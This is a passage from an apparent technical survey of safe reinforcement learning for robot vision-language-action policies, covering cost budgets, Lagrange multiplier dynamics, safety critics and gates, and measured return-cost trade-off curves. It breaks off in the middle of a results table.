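$$c_i=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{top 16}}p$$

For each starting scene, the policy proposes 16 trajectories, and training aims to keep their average cost at or below 0.2. If the safety head is certain of contact on three steps of a trajectory and certain of no contact on the rest, the cost is 3/16, or about 0.19, which is within budget. With four such contact steps, the cost is 0.25, which is over budget. The cost is 1 whether there are 16 steps of certain contact or 160.

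The budget applies to an average of the highest per-step costs, not to a violation rate or a discounted total. This average stops hundreds of harmless steps from hiding a few dangerous ones, which makes sense for a robot arm that touches an obstacle briefly. But the paper's main description of the method gives no reason for setting the budget at 0.2, and there is no obvious way to derive that number from a tolerable number of collisions.

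At SafeDojo's selected checkpoint, the average cost was 0.101, about half the budget. This too is a predicted value, and the researchers caution that it does not establish that the deployed policy satisfies the original constraint. On the simulated tasks closest to its training, the policy succeeded in 64.5 percent of episodes but in only 53.25 percent without a collision, so 11.25 percent of episodes ended in success after at least one collision. These collisions do not contradict the reported cost, because a budget above zero permits some contact, but they show that a reader cannot infer the collision rate from that cost.

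The researchers tested the safety head on held-out data. Across the four groups of tasks, it gave a randomly chosen contact step a higher probability than a randomly chosen contact-free one 91 to 97 percent of the time (a measure called ROC-AUC). This is good evidence that it ranks steps correctly, but checking a policy against a budget of 0.2 also requires the probabilities themselves to be accurate. If the safety head halved every estimate, its ROC-AUC would stay the same, but a policy with a true average of 0.3 would appear to meet the budget, with an estimated average of 0.15.

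The estimates may be too high or too low for two reasons. First, half of the 1,500 simulated trajectories used to train these components contain a collision, and the trained policy may collide at a different rate. Second, for the real robot, the researchers added 50 collision-free demonstrations per task and no unsafe ones, so the safety head was never trained on a real collision. The trained policy still had the best average result in their physical trials, with 70 percent of attempts both successful and safe, although the researchers advise caution because they ran few trials.

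SafeDojo's results also depend on a setting other than the budget. On one task, the researchers varied the starting value of the Lagrange multiplier, the weight on the safety cost:

| Starting weight | Task success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 38% |
| 0.2 | 74% | 58% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 26% |

Policy training lasts only 20 to 100 updates. With the published step size, the weight would take about 40 updates to fall from 0.2 to zero if the policy's cost stayed at 0.101. In a short run, the starting weight can therefore influence the policy as much as the budget does, even though the budget is supposed to express the safety requirement.

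### Separate budgets for separate harms

A single budget allows one kind of harm to offset another. The first version of the SafeVLA paper distinguishes robot cost, for collisions with things that could damage the robot, from object cost, for moving or tilting objects beyond a set distance or angle. The changes from FLaRe to SafeVLA were:

| Task | Robot cost | Object cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-ObjNav | 12.021 to 1.698 (−86%) | 0.335 to 0.156 (−53%) |
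| Safety-PickUp | 5.526 to 0.246 (−96%) | 1.550 to 0.126 (−92%) |
| Safety-Fetch | 41.407 to 7.930 (−81%) | 1.957 to 0.154 (−92%) |

On the navigation task, a separate 20 percent budget for object cost would have been 0.067. SafeVLA's object cost is more than twice that, but its total cost is well within the combined budget. Robot collisions were initially so much more common that reducing them was enough to meet the combined budget.

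Separate budgets would prevent this, but the designer would have to justify each one, and rare harms are hard to measure. At 0.067 per episode, a test of 200 episodes would contain about 13 units of object cost. If these came from independent events, chance would move the measured average up or down by about a quarter, so a policy could pass or fail depending on which houses were in the test.

### Budgets set after training

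A policy can also take its budget as an input, along with the camera images and the instruction. This is common in offline safe reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes. During training, the policy sees each episode labelled with its cumulative cost and learns which behaviour goes with which cost. An operator could then set a budget of 5 in a storeroom and 0.5 in a kitchen without retraining the policy. But the policy can be relied on only for budgets that the recordings cover. If almost every recorded episode has a cost above 2, the policy has to extrapolate when given a budget of 0.5.

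*BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) presents another way to make the choice at run time. The policy, the VLA model OpenVLA-OFT, generates several candidate actions, and a separate predictor estimates how likely each one is to cause a violation. If every estimate is above a cut-off, the robot abstains. The operator chooses the permitted violation rate, and a procedure called conformal risk control uses examples with known outcomes to calculate how strict the cut-off must be.

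On two groups of LIBERO tasks, the median results were:

| Tasks | Permitted rate | Realised rate | Share not abstained | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 5% | 2.7% | 78% | 70% |
| Object | 10% | 6.1% | 97% | 70% |
| Spatial | 5% | 3.4% | 74% | 72% |
| Spatial | 10% | 7.2% | 95% | 73% |

Without abstention, success on the object tasks was 68 percent. It did not fall at a permitted rate of 5 percent, because most of the candidates the robot refused would have failed anyway. At a permitted rate of 1 percent, the robot abstained every time.

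The realised rates in the table are medians over many random splits of the data into calibration and test sets. At the 5 percent setting, the violation rate stayed within the limit on 86 percent of splits for the object tasks and 83 percent for the spatial tasks. An operator who calibrates once therefore has roughly a one in six or seven chance of exceeding the chosen rate. When the method used disagreement among the candidate actions instead of the trained predictor, the violation rate stayed within the limit on only 12 percent of splits.

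### When the budget is not used up

Several of these systems ended well below their limits. SafeVLA used 26 percent of its budget on the pick-up task, SafeDojo used about half of its budget, and the abstaining policy reached between 54 and 72 percent of the permitted rate. A low figure does not necessarily mean the policy is too cautious. On the pick-up task, SafeVLA succeeded slightly more often than FLaRe (92.8 against 91.2 percent), so there is no sign that using more of the budget would have helped.

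Some training methods deliberately leave a margin. The standard CMDP gives a policy no credit for being further below its budget, but Hazra and colleagues add a bonus for it. Their reasoning is that policies trained right up to the limit tend to become unstable there. If $x$ is the amount by which a policy's cost exceeds the budget, their penalty is proportional to $x$ when $x$ is positive. When $x$ is negative, the penalty becomes a bonus that levels off:

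$$\alpha\left(e^{x/\alpha}-1\right)$$

With $\alpha=1$, a policy that is one unit under budget gets 63 percent of the maximum bonus, and a policy that is three units under gets 95 percent. The bonus levels off because one that kept growing could make the robot avoid all risk and never reach its goal. The size of the resulting margin depends on the units of the cost. Three units is a small part of a budget of 25 but more than all of SafeVLA's navigation budget, so reusing $\alpha$ on another task can cause the same trouble as reusing the limit.

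Because of these margins, two policies with the same nominal budget may have been trained to quite different levels of safety. Comparing their success rates is informative only alongside the cost each policy incurred on the test tasks. A designer who needs a particular realised cost can start with a nominal budget and adjust it on validation tasks.

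## How training turns a budget into behaviour

Two training methods can aim for the same budget and produce quite different policies. On the Safety-CHORES fetching task, Tayal and Nambi trained their ShieldVLA policy with a budget of 8.67 per episode, which is 20 percent of FLaRe's cost, the same rule as in the SafeVLA paper. The trained policy had an average cost of 5.50 and a success rate of 49 percent. Their re-run of SafeVLA went slightly over budget, with a cost of 8.98, and had a success rate of 34 percent.

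A budget rules out some policies. The policy that training reaches among the rest depends on how strongly the method penalises cost, in which situations, and for how long.

### The multiplier as a price

The standard method alternates between two updates. It improves the policy for a while against the score $J_R-\lambda J_C$, expected return minus $\lambda$ times expected cost. Then it measures the average cost $\hat J_C$ over recent episodes and changes the multiplier:

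$$\lambda\;\leftarrow\;\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(\hat J_C-b)\big)$$

Here $b$ is the budget and $\alpha$ is a step size. The multiplier stops moving when the cost equals the budget, or when it has reached zero and the cost is no higher than the budget. (If no policy can meet the budget, it keeps rising.)

An invented example shows what value it should settle at. Suppose a robot that fetches objects has four behaviours available:

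| Behaviour | Success | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 0 |
| Long detour | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| Careful route | 0.86 | 2 |
| Shortcut | 0.90 | 10 |

The robot may also choose between behaviours at random at the start of each episode. For a given budget, the best choice is a mixture of the two behaviours whose costs lie on either side of it:

| Budget | Best mixture | Success | Multiplier |
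|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62.5% careful route, 37.5% shortcut | 0.875 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 67% long detour, 33% careful route | 0.69 | 0.173 |
| 0.3 | 40% stand still, 60% long detour | 0.36 | 1.2 |

The multiplier in each row is the success gained per unit of extra budget. Going from the long detour to the careful route adds 0.26 to success and 1.5 to cost, so the multiplier is 0.26/1.5, or 0.173. At a budget of 1, allowing another 0.1 of cost would therefore raise success by about 1.7 percentage points. The same increase would add 12 points at a budget of 0.3 and only 0.05 points at a budget of 5.

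This holds in general. Let $f(b)$ be the highest success that any mixture can reach within budget $b$, and let $D(\lambda)$ be the highest value of success minus $\lambda$ times cost over all behaviours. A mixture within budget costs at most $b$, so its success is at most $D(\lambda)+\lambda b$. Therefore

$$f(b)\;\le\;D(\lambda)+\lambda b\qquad\text{for every }\lambda\ge 0.$$

The right-hand side is a straight line in $b$ with slope $\lambda$, and the curve $f$ never rises above it. The best multiplier gives a line that touches the curve at the chosen budget, where the two have the same slope. With $\lambda=0.173$, the long detour and the careful route both score 0.513, and the line gives $0.513+0.173$, or about 0.69, at a budget of 1. At a budget of 2 the curve has a corner, and any multiplier from 0.005 to 0.173 is equally good. Above a budget of 10 the robot can always take the shortcut,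 and the multiplier is zero because more budget would not help.

In the bottom row of the table, where the budget is 0.3, the best policy stands still in 40 percent of episodes. No other policy within that budget succeeds more often, though an observer might call this one over-cautious. The caution comes from the budget and the available behaviours, so better training could remove it only by finding a new behaviour, such as a detour that uses less of the budget.

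In real training, the multiplier is measured in reward per unit of discounted cost, and the reward often includes bonuses for partial progress. Doubling every reward would double the multiplier without changing the best policy. A robot trained with a multiplier of 5 in one paper is therefore not necessarily more careful than a robot trained with a multiplier of 0.5 in another.

### Why a single saved policy can miss the budget

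The update rule may not settle, even in this simple example. Suppose the budget is 1, the step size is 0.01, the multiplier starts at zero, and the robot switches to the highest-scoring behaviour after each update. It begins with the shortcut, whose cost exceeds the budget by 9, so the multiplier rises to 0.09. The robot then takes the careful route, and the multiplier rises in steps of 0.01 to 0.18, where the long detour scores higher. The detour's cost is below the budget, so the multiplier falls to 0.175 and then 0.17, where the careful route scores highest again and the cycle repeats.

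Over each cycle of three updates, the robot uses the detour twice and the careful route once. Its average cost is exactly 1, and its average success is the optimal 0.69. But a policy saved at any one update uses either the detour, at half the budget, or the careful route, at twice the budget. Real networks change gradually and can learn to mix behaviours, which makes the jumps smaller, but the choice of checkpoint still matters whenever the cost rises and falls during training.

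A tight budget also takes longer to enforce. With a budget of 0.3 and the same step size, the multiplier has to climb to 1.2. Once the robot is using the long detour, each update adds only 0.002, so the climb takes about 500 updates. After 100 updates, the robot would still be taking the detour every time, at a cost of 0.5. The multiplier can also start too high. With a budget of 1 and a starting multiplier of 2, standing still scores best for the first 80 updates, so a learning robot would get little practice at the task during that time.

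### Oscillation and damping

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explained the oscillation in terms of control engineering. The standard multiplier is a running total of every past excess over the budget, which engineers call integral control. The delay this causes is easy to see with invented numbers. Suppose the budget is 2 and the cost falls steadily from 8:

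| Cost | Excess | Standard multiplier | With a proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The standard multiplier peaks just as the cost falls to the budget. The penalty is then strongest when the policy no longer needs correcting, so the cost keeps falling and the robot becomes over-cautious. The multiplier falls only while the cost is below budget, so it is lowest when the cost rises past the budget again. Stooke and colleagues observed this pattern, with the multiplier a quarter of a cycle behind the cost, while training a simulated four-legged robot with a cost budget of 200.

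Their remedy adds two terms. With $e_k$ as the excess at update $k$, the multiplier becomes

$$\lambda_k=\max\Big(0,\;K_I\sum_{j\le k}e_j+K_P\,e_k+K_D\,\max(0,\,e_k-e_{k-1})\Big)$$

The proportional term, weighted by $K_P$, responds to the present excess and disappears once the cost returns to the budget. In the last column of the table, where $K_I$ is 0.01 and $K_P$ is 0.02, the penalty starts high and is already falling before the cost reaches the budget. The derivative term, weighted by $K_D$, raises the penalty when the cost is climbing and is zero when the cost is falling, so it does not hold back a decrease. John Platt and Alan Barr showed in 1988 that this kind of learning follows the equation of a damped oscillator, like a weight on a spring. Stooke and colleagues proved that the proportional term can only add damping. They warn that the derivative term, though it anticipates changes,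 may itself cause instability.

In their example, the added terms damped the swings and kept the robot's cost at the limit. The aim was to keep a robot safe during training as well as afterwards. When a VLA policy learns in simulation, violations during training harm nobody, so the main benefit of damping is that the final result depends less on when training stops.

The designer must tune the method's three gains. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds that the method lacks theoretical guarantees and often does no better in practice than the standard update.

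Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from a more basic problem. For a fixed policy with average cost $c$ and budget $b$, the multiplier's part of the objective is $\lambda(b-c)$, which training minimises over $\lambda$. This is linear in $\lambda$, so its minimum is always at one end of the permitted range. With a budget of 2, the best penalty is zero at a cost of 1.99 and the maximum at a cost of 2.01. Small gradient steps avoid that jump but introduce the delay described above.

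Adding a term $\lambda^2/(2k)$ makes the multiplier respond gradually. For a fixed policy, the best multiplier is then $k(c-b)$, up to the maximum, when the cost is over budget, and zero otherwise. The penalty still begins only after a violation, so Yu and colleagues add a second average, $m$, that gives more weight to episodes with a high penalised return. They switch the penalty on when $c+m$ exceeds $b$.

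Suppose half of a robot's episodes succeed at a cost of 3 and half fail at a cost of 0. The ordinary average cost is 1.5, which is within a budget of 2. The weighted average $m$ is higher than 1.5 because successful episodes have more reward and so get more weight. The sum of the two averages exceeds 2, so the policy receives a penalty even though its average cost is within budget. If every episode had the same cost, the two averages would be equal and the penalty would begin at half the budget.

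Between its extremes, the multiplier settles where $c+m=b+\lambda/k$, so the final cost depends on $k$ as well as on the budget $b$. The cost equals the budget only if $k$ matches the optimal multiplier, which the designer does not know beforehand. Yu and colleagues prove bounds on how far the result can be from the constraint and from the best reward.

They report that their policies earned competitive rewards and tracked the budget more closely in tests on simulated walking robots and on HASARD, a set of first-person video-game tasks. In 6 of the 18 HASARD settings, their policy earned more than a human baseline while staying within budget on average. These were not VLA policies, and the comparison with humans does not isolate the effect of the new multiplier.

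### SafeDojo's starting weight

Damping is of little use if training ends before the multiplier, the weight on cost, has moved far. *SafeDojo* trains for only 20 to 100 updates. Its step size of 0.05 and budget of 0.2 let the multiplier fall by at most 0.01 per update and rise by at most 0.04. If the multiplier starts at 0.6, it is still at least 0.4 after 20 updates, however safe the policy has become.

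The researchers varied SafeDojo's starting weight on only one task, in which the arm must move a bowl onto a plate without touching a nearby obstacle. Safe success ranged from 26 percent with a starting weight of 0.6 to 58 percent with 0.2, and a weight of 0.1 gave 38 percent. SafeVLA and WMPO, a method with no safety constraint, also each reached 38 percent, so the starting weight determined whether SafeDojo beat, matched or trailed these baselines on that task.

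The researchers chose 0.2 for their main experiments, and the 58 percent in this comparison is also their published test result for the task. Choosing a setting on a test task can inflate the result. The effect on the overall average is probably small, because the task is one of 16. If its safe success were 48 percent instead of 58, the average would fall from 53.25 to about 52.6 percent. It is unknown whether 0.2 is also a good starting point for the other 15 tasks.

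The lowest starting weight also gave low task success (46 percent, against 74 percent with a weight of 0.2), although with perfect optimisation a smaller penalty would never reduce success. The researchers' explanation is that the starting weight changes which trajectories the policy tries early on, which can lead training to a different result.

Another experiment on the same task compared adaptive and fixed weights, both starting from 0.3:

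| Weight on cost | Task success | Safe success | Success but unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 60% | 48% | 12% |
| Fixed at 0.3 | 68% | 46% | 22% |

The last column is calculated by subtraction. Letting the weight adapt reduced unsafe success by 10 points but raised safe success by only 2. Even with 100 test episodes per version, chance could easily produce a 2-point difference. Starting the adaptive version from 0.2 instead of 0.3 changed safe success by 10 points.

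SafeDojo's weight also doesn't fix how much reward offsets a unit of cost, because the method rescales both. For each scene, it compares 16 proposed trajectories and rescales their rewards and costs separately, so that each set has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A weight of 0.2 means that one standard deviation of cost counts for a fifth as much as one standard deviation of reward. If the costs of all 16 trajectories fall tenfold, their rescaled costs stay the same, and the safest trajectory keeps the same advantage over the riskiest. Training can therefore keep pushing cost down when little harm is left to avoid, until the weight reaches zero. This may help explain why the average predicted cost ended at half the budget.

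### Fixed penalties in the SafeVLA experiments

Zhang and colleagues also trained SafeVLA with several fixed penalty weights to test whether the multiplier needs to adapt. They report that the adaptive version succeeded more often than any fixed-weight version that met the same cost limit.

A related baseline gives a sense of what can go wrong. FLaRe-RS, which subtracts safety costs from the reward, missed the 20 percent budget on all three tasks (for navigation, that is 20 percent of FLaRe's converged cost of 11.5982):

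| Task | 20% budget | FLaRe-RS cost | FLaRe-RS success | SafeVLA success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-ObjNav | 2.32 | 4.755 | 75.0% | 86.5% |
| Safety-PickUp | 1.42 | 7.496 | 91.8% | 92.8% |
| Safety-Fetch | 8.67 | 18.19 | 45.0% | 63.7% |

On the pick-up task, the penalty was too weak to visibly reduce cost, and FLaRe without any penalty had a slightly lower cost of 7.076. On the fetching task, the penalty reduced FLaRe's cost by more than half but also lowered success by 15.5 points.

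FLaRe-RS had lower success and higher cost than SafeVLA on every task, which an incorrect penalty weight cannot fully explain. A policy that maximised reward minus a fixed penalty would lie on the trade-off curve, though perhaps not at the point the designer wanted. FLaRe-RS's training therefore fell short of the best policy for its own objective, at least if reward closely follows success. One plausible reason is that a fixed penalty applies in full from the first update, when the robot still collides often and has learned little about the task, while an adaptive multiplier can start small and grow.

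The value of the fixed-weight experiment depends on how closely the weights were spaced. In the four-behaviour example with a budget of 1, every fixed weight between 0.173 and 1.2 gives the long detour, with a success of 0.60. The best mixture reaches 0.69, but no fixed weight reliably selects it. Part of an adaptive method's advantage may therefore come from reaching trade-offs between those that a coarse set of fixed weights produces.

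### Penalising only the unsafe states

A single multiplier gives constraint violations the same weight wherever they occur. A robot might need a high multiplier to keep it from touching a lit stove, while a low one would be enough to keep it from brushing against a door frame. Zhang, Yang and colleagues argue that a policy trained with a single multiplier tends to be too cautious in safe places and still unsafe in hazardous ones. They use a neural network that outputs a separate multiplier for each situation.

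A network that sets the penalty multiplier for each situation can spread a high penalty from a hazard to safe positions nearby, and it can lose the penalty for a hazard that the policy has stopped visiting. To make training steadier, one method first calculates a target multiplier for each visited situation, $\max(0,\lambda+\rho F)$, where $F$ measures future violations and $\rho$ is a penalty factor, and then fits the network to those targets. It also adds a penalty on the square of the violation, which takes effect immediately, while the multipliers are still adjusting. Its reported safety and return are better than those of earlier methods.

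ShieldVLA makes a simpler, yes-or-no distinction. A second network, the safety critic, estimates whether the robot can still stay safe after a given action. Its input during training is a safety margin $\ell(o)$, which is positive when the camera view $o$ is safe and negative when there is a violation. To obtain this margin, Tayal and Nambi have a vision-language model rate each frame on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room there is to manoeuvre. The critic's estimate $Q$ then moves towards

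$$(1-\gamma)\,\ell(o)+\gamma\,\min\{\ell(o),\,Q(o',a')\}$$

where $o'$ and $a'$ are the next view and action. With $\gamma$ close to 1, this is roughly the lowest margin still to come. If the margins along a path are 0.5, 0.3 and −0.1, the estimate is already close to −0.1 at the first step, so the critic can mark the approach to a collision as well as the collision itself.

The gate uses this estimate to determine what the policy learns from each step. If $Q$ is above a small threshold, the policy learns only from the task reward. Otherwise, it learns only to increase $Q$. A coefficient scales this safety update, rising when the average cost exceeds the budget and falling when it does not. Unlike the usual multiplier, it has a lower limit of 0.5. A policy that is well under budget therefore still gets a safety update in every state where $Q$ is below the threshold, which is one possible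 reason ShieldVLA ended so far below its fetching budget.

Tayal and Nambi tested the gate against a penalty that used the same critic, on a task in which a small wheeled robot must reach a coloured ball past an obstacle. SafeVLA's result on this task helps to separate the effects:

| Method | Success | Cumulative cost |
|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA | 0.34 | 14.6 |
| Same critic, used as a penalty | 0.33 | 7.80 |
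| Same critic, used as a gate | 0.54 | 6.90 |

Most of the cost reduction came with the critic, and almost all of the gain in success came with the gate. With 200 test episodes for each policy, the 21-point gap in success has a sampling error of about 5 points. The 0.90 gap in cost is less certain and could partly reflect variation between training runs, since three runs of the gated version had a standard deviation of 0.43. The test covers only one of the five environments. Both costs are above the training budget of 3.0, but the test episodes could last four times as long as the training episodes.

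Tayal and Nambi attribute the gain to leaving safe states free of any penalty, but their experiment is better evidence for ignoring the task reward in unsafe states. Their penalty is proportional to $\max(0,-Q)$, which is already zero wherever the critic's estimate is positive, so neither version penalises clearly safe states. The main difference is in unsafe states, where the penalty version still learns from the task reward and the gated version does not.

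A gate's behaviour also depends on the margins used to train its critic. When Tayal and Nambi replaced these graded ratings with a record of collision or no collision, success on the wheeled-robot task fell from 0.54 to 0.31 and cost fell from 6.90 to 2.80. They suggest that the gate triggered too early and kept the policy away from safe parts of the room. This does not explain the results on the fetching task, where the same change raised success from 0.49 to 0.60 and cost from 5.50 to 7.14.

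## What measured trade-off curves look like

Researchers can trace a trade-off curve by fixing the task and training method, varying one setting that controls caution, and measuring task success and constraint violation at each value. The setting may be the limit on violations, the weight of the penalty for them, or the threshold at which a safety mechanism activates.

Published sweeps show all three parts of the trade-off curve that is usually expected, but seldom on the same task. In the expected curve, starting from a reward-only policy, violations can first be reduced with almost no loss of success, because many collisions did nothing to help the robot finish. Further reductions lower success more noticeably because they require detours or slower movement. Close to zero violations, success collapses, because almost every way of doing the task carries some risk. Some of the collapses in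 published sweeps probably reflect failed training more than any limit of the task.

Many published tables, including those in Luo et al. and Fan et al., give one point per policy rather than a sweep. The policies in these two papers also differ in design and training data. For example, on the SafeStage tasks with a hazard on the way, DreamZero had the lowest violation rate (63 percent), although it completed fewer tasks overall than Cosmos3 and $\pi_{0.5}$. This comparison doesn't show how much success Cosmos3 would lose if its developers trained it to be more careful.

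Other benchmarks collect the data for a trade-off curve but report averages. Zuxin Liu and colleagues released DSRL, a collection of datasets for offline safe reinforcement learning, in 2023. It comes with results at three cost limits per task, but the main table averages them. A method that does moderately well at every limit can then look the same as one that does very well at a loose limit and fails at a strict one.

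### Twenty-five penalty weights on eight tasks

*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) maps return against cost on eight simulated tasks, using 2,000 training runs. In four of them, a small robot on a flat surface has to circle, reach goals, press buttons or push an object while avoiding certain areas or objects. In the other four, a legged robot has to run as fast as it can under a speed limit.

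The researchers tried 25 fixed multipliers on each task, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10, with ten seeds (different random starting points for training) per multiplier. Each run lasted 35 million steps, and they averaged return and cost over the last 5 percent of training. They rescaled the two training signals so that a multiplier of 1 gives reward and cost equal influence on the policy. Cost's share of the influence therefore ranges from 9 percent at a multiplier of 0.1 to 91 percent at a multiplier of 10.

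They single out three shapes:

| Task | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|
| Circling | Steep below a cost of about 20, nearly flat above it |
| Pressing buttons | Roughly the same slope throughout |
| One-legged hopping | Steep below a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, then steep again |

Of these three curves, only the one for the circling task resembles the expected curve. On the button task, every reduction in cost also reduces return.

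The researchers also trained policies with the standard self-adjusting multiplier at two cost limits. On the four tasks with the small robot, the averages over ten seeds were:

| Task | Limit 25: return (cost) | Limit 10: return (cost) | Change in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling | 41.8 (19.9) | 42.4 (9.6) | +2% |
| Reaching goals | 22.8 (25.5) | 6.6 (9.1) | −71% |
| Pressing buttons | 5.6 (26.7) | 0.5 (7.8) | −92% |
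| Pushing | 4.4 (25.4) | 0.6 (8.9) | −87% |

The same tightening of the limit did not reduce return on one task but eliminated most of it on the other three. Comparing algorithms at the traditional limit of 25 therefore tests them on the flat part of some curves and the steep part of others. Spoor and colleagues found that the best way to update the multiplier changed with the limit, even on the same task. They recommend testing every task at two or three limits, chosen from steep and flat regions of its curve (20 and 150 for circling, 15 and 40 for reaching goals).

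This comparison also depends on the realised costs. On the goal task with a cost limit of 10, the PID version of the multiplier achieved a return of 22.3, more than three times that of the standard version. But its average cost was 27.5, above the limit, so it was simply on a different part of the trade-off curve.

The circling curve may stay flat down to an even lower cost than the researchers' description implies. In two of their tests, policies with an average cost of about 4 still had returns of 41 and 43, so most of the steep drop may lie below 4, well under the 20 they mention.

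*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) later tested directly whether penalizing violations can reduce them without lowering return. It studies policies that adapt to a new task from the record of their own recent episodes. The sweep tried eight fixed penalty multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 and looked for the one with the fewest violations whose return was no more than two standard errors below the return with no penalty. This rule selected 1 on PointGoal, where a simple robot has to reach goals. On CarGoal, the version with a car-like robot, even a multiplier of 0.3 lowered the return by more than two standard errors. Noisier measurements make a real loss harder to detect, so this rule can then accept larger multipliers that do lower the return.

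### Return is not success

These sweeps measure return, so their curves may fall where a curve of success would stay flat. In the goal-reaching task, the robot gets a new goal each time it reaches one, so a fall in return from 22.8 to 6.6 means it gets much less done in the same time. But a household robot that takes twice as long to fetch one mug may lose some discounted return and still fetch the mug.

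Return can also stay high when the robot no longer completes the task. In Tayal and Nambi's wheeled-robot task, the reward at each step is twice the distance (in metres) the robot has moved closer to the coloured ball, plus up to 0.05 for facing the ball and up to 0.1 for being near it. Getting within 0.5 m earns a bonus of 5 and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts 100 steps.

In an invented example, a robot starts 3 m from the ball, faces it and drives 10 cm per step with nothing in its way. It arrives after 26 steps with a return of about 11.7. A second robot stops 0.6 m from the ball, perhaps because something nearby looks risky, and faces it until time runs out. Its return is about 12.3, even though it fails the task. With discounting at 0.99 per step, the first robot's return is higher, but the second still gets 90 percent as much. On a task with this reward, a sweep could have a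 long stretch where the return stays flat but the robot never finishes.

### Hollows in the curve

The hopping curve is steep, then flatter, then steep again, so part of it dips below the straight line between the points on either side. The dip can't be a real limit on average performance, because choosing randomly between the policies at those two points before each episode, with suitable probabilities, gives averages anywhere on that line.

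The figures from Spoor and colleagues provide an example:

| Hopping policy | Average return | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard multiplier, limit 25 | 1,683 | 25 |
| Fixed multiplier, limit 400 | 1,980 | 429 |
| PID multiplier, limit 400 | 1,713 | 347 |
| Mixture: first policy in 20% of episodes, second in 80% | 1,920 | 348 |

The mixture's return is 12 percent higher than the PID policy's, at almost the same average cost. The size of this gain is uncertain because the fixed-multiplier policy's return had a standard deviation of 623 across seeds, but the same reasoning applies to any dip in a trade-off curve that repeated measurements confirm.

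Randomising between two policies works for any measure that is an average over episodes, including the task success rate, the safe success rate and the violation rate. It doesn't help with a limit on each episode. The mixture meets a limit of 400 on average, but in four out of five episodes the robot runs a policy whose average cost is 429. The random choice also has to be made before the episode starts. If one policy goes around a table to the left and the other to the right, a robot that switches between them on the way may drive into the table.

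### Comparing a policy with standing still

A robot that refuses a third of its tasks at random cuts both its success rate and its average constraint violation by a third, assuming it violates no constraints while standing still. If a more careful policy lowers success by a larger percentage than it lowers violations, the designer would do better to keep the less careful policy and have the robot refuse some tasks at random.

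Three of the four tasks in the table of cost limits fail this test. On the goal task, running the limit-25 policy in 36 percent of episodes and standing still in the rest would match the cost of the limit-10 policy and give a return of 8.1, while the trained limit-10 policy reached 6.6. That difference is small enough to be chance. Standing still part of the time would also give a return of 1.6 instead of 0.5 on the button task, and 1.5 instead of 0.6 on the pushing task. Variation between seeds can't easily explain those two gaps.

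The strict policies on these two tasks therefore perform worse than the best the robot could do at the same level of constraint violation, and some of the apparent collapse in task success comes from training. One plausible reason is that a heavy penalty early in training leaves the robot little practice at the task.

*Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) reports results on Safety Gym tasks with the cost limit lowered from the usual 25 to 0. At that limit, the Lagrangian methods could no longer earn a reasonable reward, which the paper attributes to unstable training. The paper's own method, which combines reinforcement learning with a trajectory optimiser, earned far more reward with very little cost. So there were nearly safe ways to do these tasks that the Lagrangian methods had failed to find.

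Sometimes a sweep over budgets produces no trade-off curve. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) trained a Lagrangian method on a simulated racing task with safety cost budgets of 15, 25 and 35, using one seed and a million steps for each. The policy exceeded tighter budgets by larger amounts, and the paper concludes that the method has no usable frontier in this range. The excess would grow even if the policy's safety cost stayed the same, so the budget may have had little effect on the policy. With one run per budget, it is hard to tell.

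A measured curve therefore depends on the training method as well as the task. *SHAPO* (2026) proposes a different way of updating the policy and reports a better return-cost frontier than the unmodified algorithms in every setting tested. If a tight budget ruins a policy's performance, it is reasonable to try another training method before giving up on the budget.

### Sweeps on policies that follow instructions

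Few sweeps measure success for VLA policies, and those that do are small. Zhang and colleagues tried three budgets for SafeVLA, which cover the flat part of a curve and perhaps the start of a bend. Tayal and Nambi swept ShieldVLA's gate threshold on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and steers past round obstacles. The car's controller takes camera images and a verbal goal, but it is a small network built for the test, not a full VLA policy.

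A higher threshold means that the policy learns from the safety signal alone in more situations. For the first four thresholds, the averages over 200 test episodes were:

| Gate threshold | Task success | Cumulative cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 4.24 |
| 0.05 | 46% | 0.82 |
| 0.10 | 43% | 0.57 |
| 0.15 | 41% | 0.08 |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.05 removed 81 percent of the constraint cost with no loss of success. Raising it further to 0.15 removed 90 percent of the remaining cost and lowered success by 5 percentage points. Each success rate has a sampling error of about 3.5 points, so the curve could be flat up to 0.15. At a threshold of 0.20, success was 37 percent.

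The sweep does not fit well with Tayal and Nambi's main results for the same task. At a threshold of 0.20, the strictest in the sweep, the main results show a success rate of 32 percent and a cost of 1.3. The lower success could be chance, but a stricter gate should not raise the cost to sixteen times the value measured at 0.15. The two experiments probably differed in something besides the threshold.

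Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, took trained SafeVLA policies, left their weights alone, and changed only the decoder, the rule that picks the next action from those the policy considers likely. They compared four decoders:

- Policy sampling uses the policy's own choice.
- RCD weighs the policy's preference against the predicted safety margin of the next move.
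- VICS-G normally keeps the policy's choice and reconsiders it only after certain warning signs, such as an action that has just failed or led to a collision.
- VICS-S adds rules specific to the task.

On Safety-CHORES navigation, with 200 episodes per row, the results for a policy trained mainly for the task and for a safety-trained one were:

| Decoder | Task-trained: success (cost) | Safety-trained: success (cost) |
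|---|---|---|
| Policy sampling | 78.0% (7.97) | 85.0% (1.12) |
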